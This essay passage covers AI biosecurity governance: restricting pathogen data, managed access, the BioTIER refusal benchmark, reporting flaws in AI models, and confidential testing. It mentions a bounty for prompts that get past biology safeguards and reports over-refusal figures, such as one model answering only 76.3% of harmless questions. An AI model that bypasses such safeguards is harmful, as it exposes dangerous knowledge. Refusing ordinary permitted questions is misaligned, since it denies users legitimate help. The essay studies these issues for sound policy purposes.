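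*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting some biological data before it reaches the web. It divides biological data into five levels. The lowest covers nearly all of the data and has no restrictions. The other four cover data about viruses, and the highest is for measurements that could teach a model what makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, not to anything already public.

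Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed this framework. According to Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, the researchers endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI. The abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), the version in *Science*, likewise describes an appeal to prevent harm. Neither source says that the researchers endorsed the framework's five levels.

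Scientists would study the most sensitive data in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that lets approved users run their programs on the data without taking it away. Staff check the results before releasing them, and nobody may export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large models. Hiding the data even from the people running the computers is harder. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues say that special hardware might hide it for a while, but that hiding it long term may be impossible.

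Data controls provide most of the conditions that disclosure rules need and that a finished model lacks. A laboratory holds a particular dataset, and there is time to act before anyone posts it. Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to the data but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

But the proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to acquire it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that some models use only genetic sequences to predict how well viruses will spread or survive, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels would restrict. If models can infer enough from unrestricted data, the levels will need revision.

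Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) describes how scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020, and how companies were designing vaccines from such data before anyone had declared a pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions on pathogens that are causing a major outbreak. Under such a rule, a panel might have had to decide in January 2020 whether an unfamiliar virus qualified, when delay would have done the most harm and there was the least evidence to go on. An automatic exception for newly discovered outbreaks would be faster, but it would release data on a virus before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

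### Managed access

Managed access means giving sensitive material only to vetted users. A DNA screening study published in *Science* in October 2025 used it for a problem much like a software flaw. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern. The software that DNA suppliers use to detect dangerous orders missed many of the new versions. The researchers told the software's makers privately, and several released improvements before the paper came out. The improved software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, although nobody made the proteins to test whether they do.

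The paper describes the problem publicly, but IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and some of the code and reviews requests for access. Nobody could set up such an arrangement in time for the bird flu papers. It worked here because the researchers had particular files to hold back and the software's makers could improve it. However, most readers cannot check the results, and a vetted user could still leak the files.

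An organisation can manage access to tools as well as data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, to base access to a biological AI tool on the tool's risk. This is feasible while the tool runs on its developer's computers.

### Sorting questions by topic

Disclosure rules for chatbots need some way to decide which answers to restrict. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sorted 542 questions by topic and potential for misuse:

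- 249 on a small set of topics linked to catastrophe, which they want developers to leave out of training data and models to refuse for nearly everyone
- 149 on research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which models should answer only for verified scientists
- 144 on harmless biology, including commonly known facts about risky subjects, which models should answer for anyone

The criteria don't include prior publication, although common knowledge does help place a question in the open tier. A developer using the scheme therefore doesn't have to search the literature for each answer, but it has to trust the judgement of the 15 experts who wrote the questions, and its model will refuse to answer some questions whose answers people can look up.

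Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted ones, while DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, the lowest share of any model. Most models answered more than 98%. The test did not check whether the answers to restricted questions were correct, so it measures how often models answer rather than how much their answers help.

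Restricting one model may achieve little while a permissive one is available. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and adding other models raised the total only to 388. Companies usually reason that a model may give answers people could get elsewhere, which would excuse the permissive answers here. Marshall and colleagues conclude the opposite and want all leading developers to refuse the same minimum set of questions.

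### Reporting flaws in AI models

Several developers accept private reports of flaws in their models, as software makers do. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get past its safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Disclosure rules suit this kind of prompt because the finder can write it down and the company can train its filters to block it, but blocking the prompt doesn't remove the knowledge behind the answers from the model's weights.

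A single flaw may also affect many companies at once. In 2025, Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer affected. *BioTIER* reports a flaw that such a centre might handle. Most of the 52 models tested answered every question on one topic in the most dangerous tier, and that topic accounted for 42 to 45% of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered instead of refusing.

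A reporting centre could warn the developers of closed models, who could then add filters. It could also warn open-weight developers, but they could change only their future releases. Someone who finds dangerous knowledge in a model also has less influence over its developer than someone who finds a software flaw. A browser's maker has a reason to hurry if it knows that a flaw will become public after 90 days. If a biologist set a similar deadline and then published the knowledge, that might do more harm than the model, and no update could repair the harm.

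### Proving that a model knows a secret

Marshall and colleagues do not name the topic that nearly every model missed. Naming it would show attackers which questions to ask. Without the name, most readers have to take the finding on trust, although organisations with a record in AI safety can request the data.

Someone who claims that a model contains dangerous knowledge can let others check by publishing the transcript, but this creates a public source. The company could then truthfully say that the information is public, and later models could learn it from the transcript. If she withholds the transcript, the company can say that the information was already public, and outsiders can't judge whether it was.

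WMDP avoided part of the problem by removing sensitive material before publication. Scores on the remaining questions are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a model knows the dangerous material, or has lost it after unlearning.

An evaluator can also announce that a problem exists without giving its details. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has announced which product it affects and when the deadline expires. This puts pressure on the maker. It gives attackers little help, because a product such as a browser contains millions of lines of code. But in biology, the name of the subject may be most of what an attacker needs.

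She could publish only the score. Suppose she writes 20 questions about secret facts, each with one true answer and three plausible false ones. A model that guessed would get about 5 right and would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 12 or more. A score of 12 would be good evidence of knowledge, and publishing it would reveal none of the facts. But readers would have to trust that the facts were secret and that nothing in the wording gave the answers away. A model may also recognise a true statement that it would never have produced by itself.

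### Testing in confidence

An evaluator can run an open-weight model on her own computer without showing anyone her test questions. With a closed model, the questions normally pass through the developer's servers, so she must either trust the developer or arrange for a private copy of the model.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Its experts could compare the answers with classified information that Anthropic's staff were not allowed to see. In 2025, Anthropic announced a filter for nuclear questions that it had built with the agency, using a list of warning signs that the agency could share. The agency could therefore help improve the safeguards without publishing its secrets or giving them to Anthropic. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in early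 tests, but the public has to rely on the company and the agency for information about how well it works.

Such tests are limited by what the testers know. Weapons designers can recognise their own secrets in a model's answer, but nobody has a reference answer for a threat that no one has thought of. A confidential test that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since the testers may not have worded their questions the right way.

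Refusal test results can go out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in spring 2026 and again in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed about the same, so a certificate based on the spring results would have been wrong about three of the four models by July.

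Non-disclosure agreements can also let a company suppress an unwelcome result. To prevent this, the company and the testers could agree in advance that the testers will publish a verdict whatever they find, along with the number of questions, who chose them and the date of the test. The company could check the text for hazardous details but could not change the verdict. A second group with its own experts could repeat part of the test, although each additional person who sees the questions could leak them.

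Open-weight models need a stricter test because nobody can recall them after release. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for reviewing biological models during the embargo before release and considering what they might later learn from additional data. Testers would therefore have to question the model and also try retraining it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If they found dangerous knowledge, the developer could still keep the weights private.
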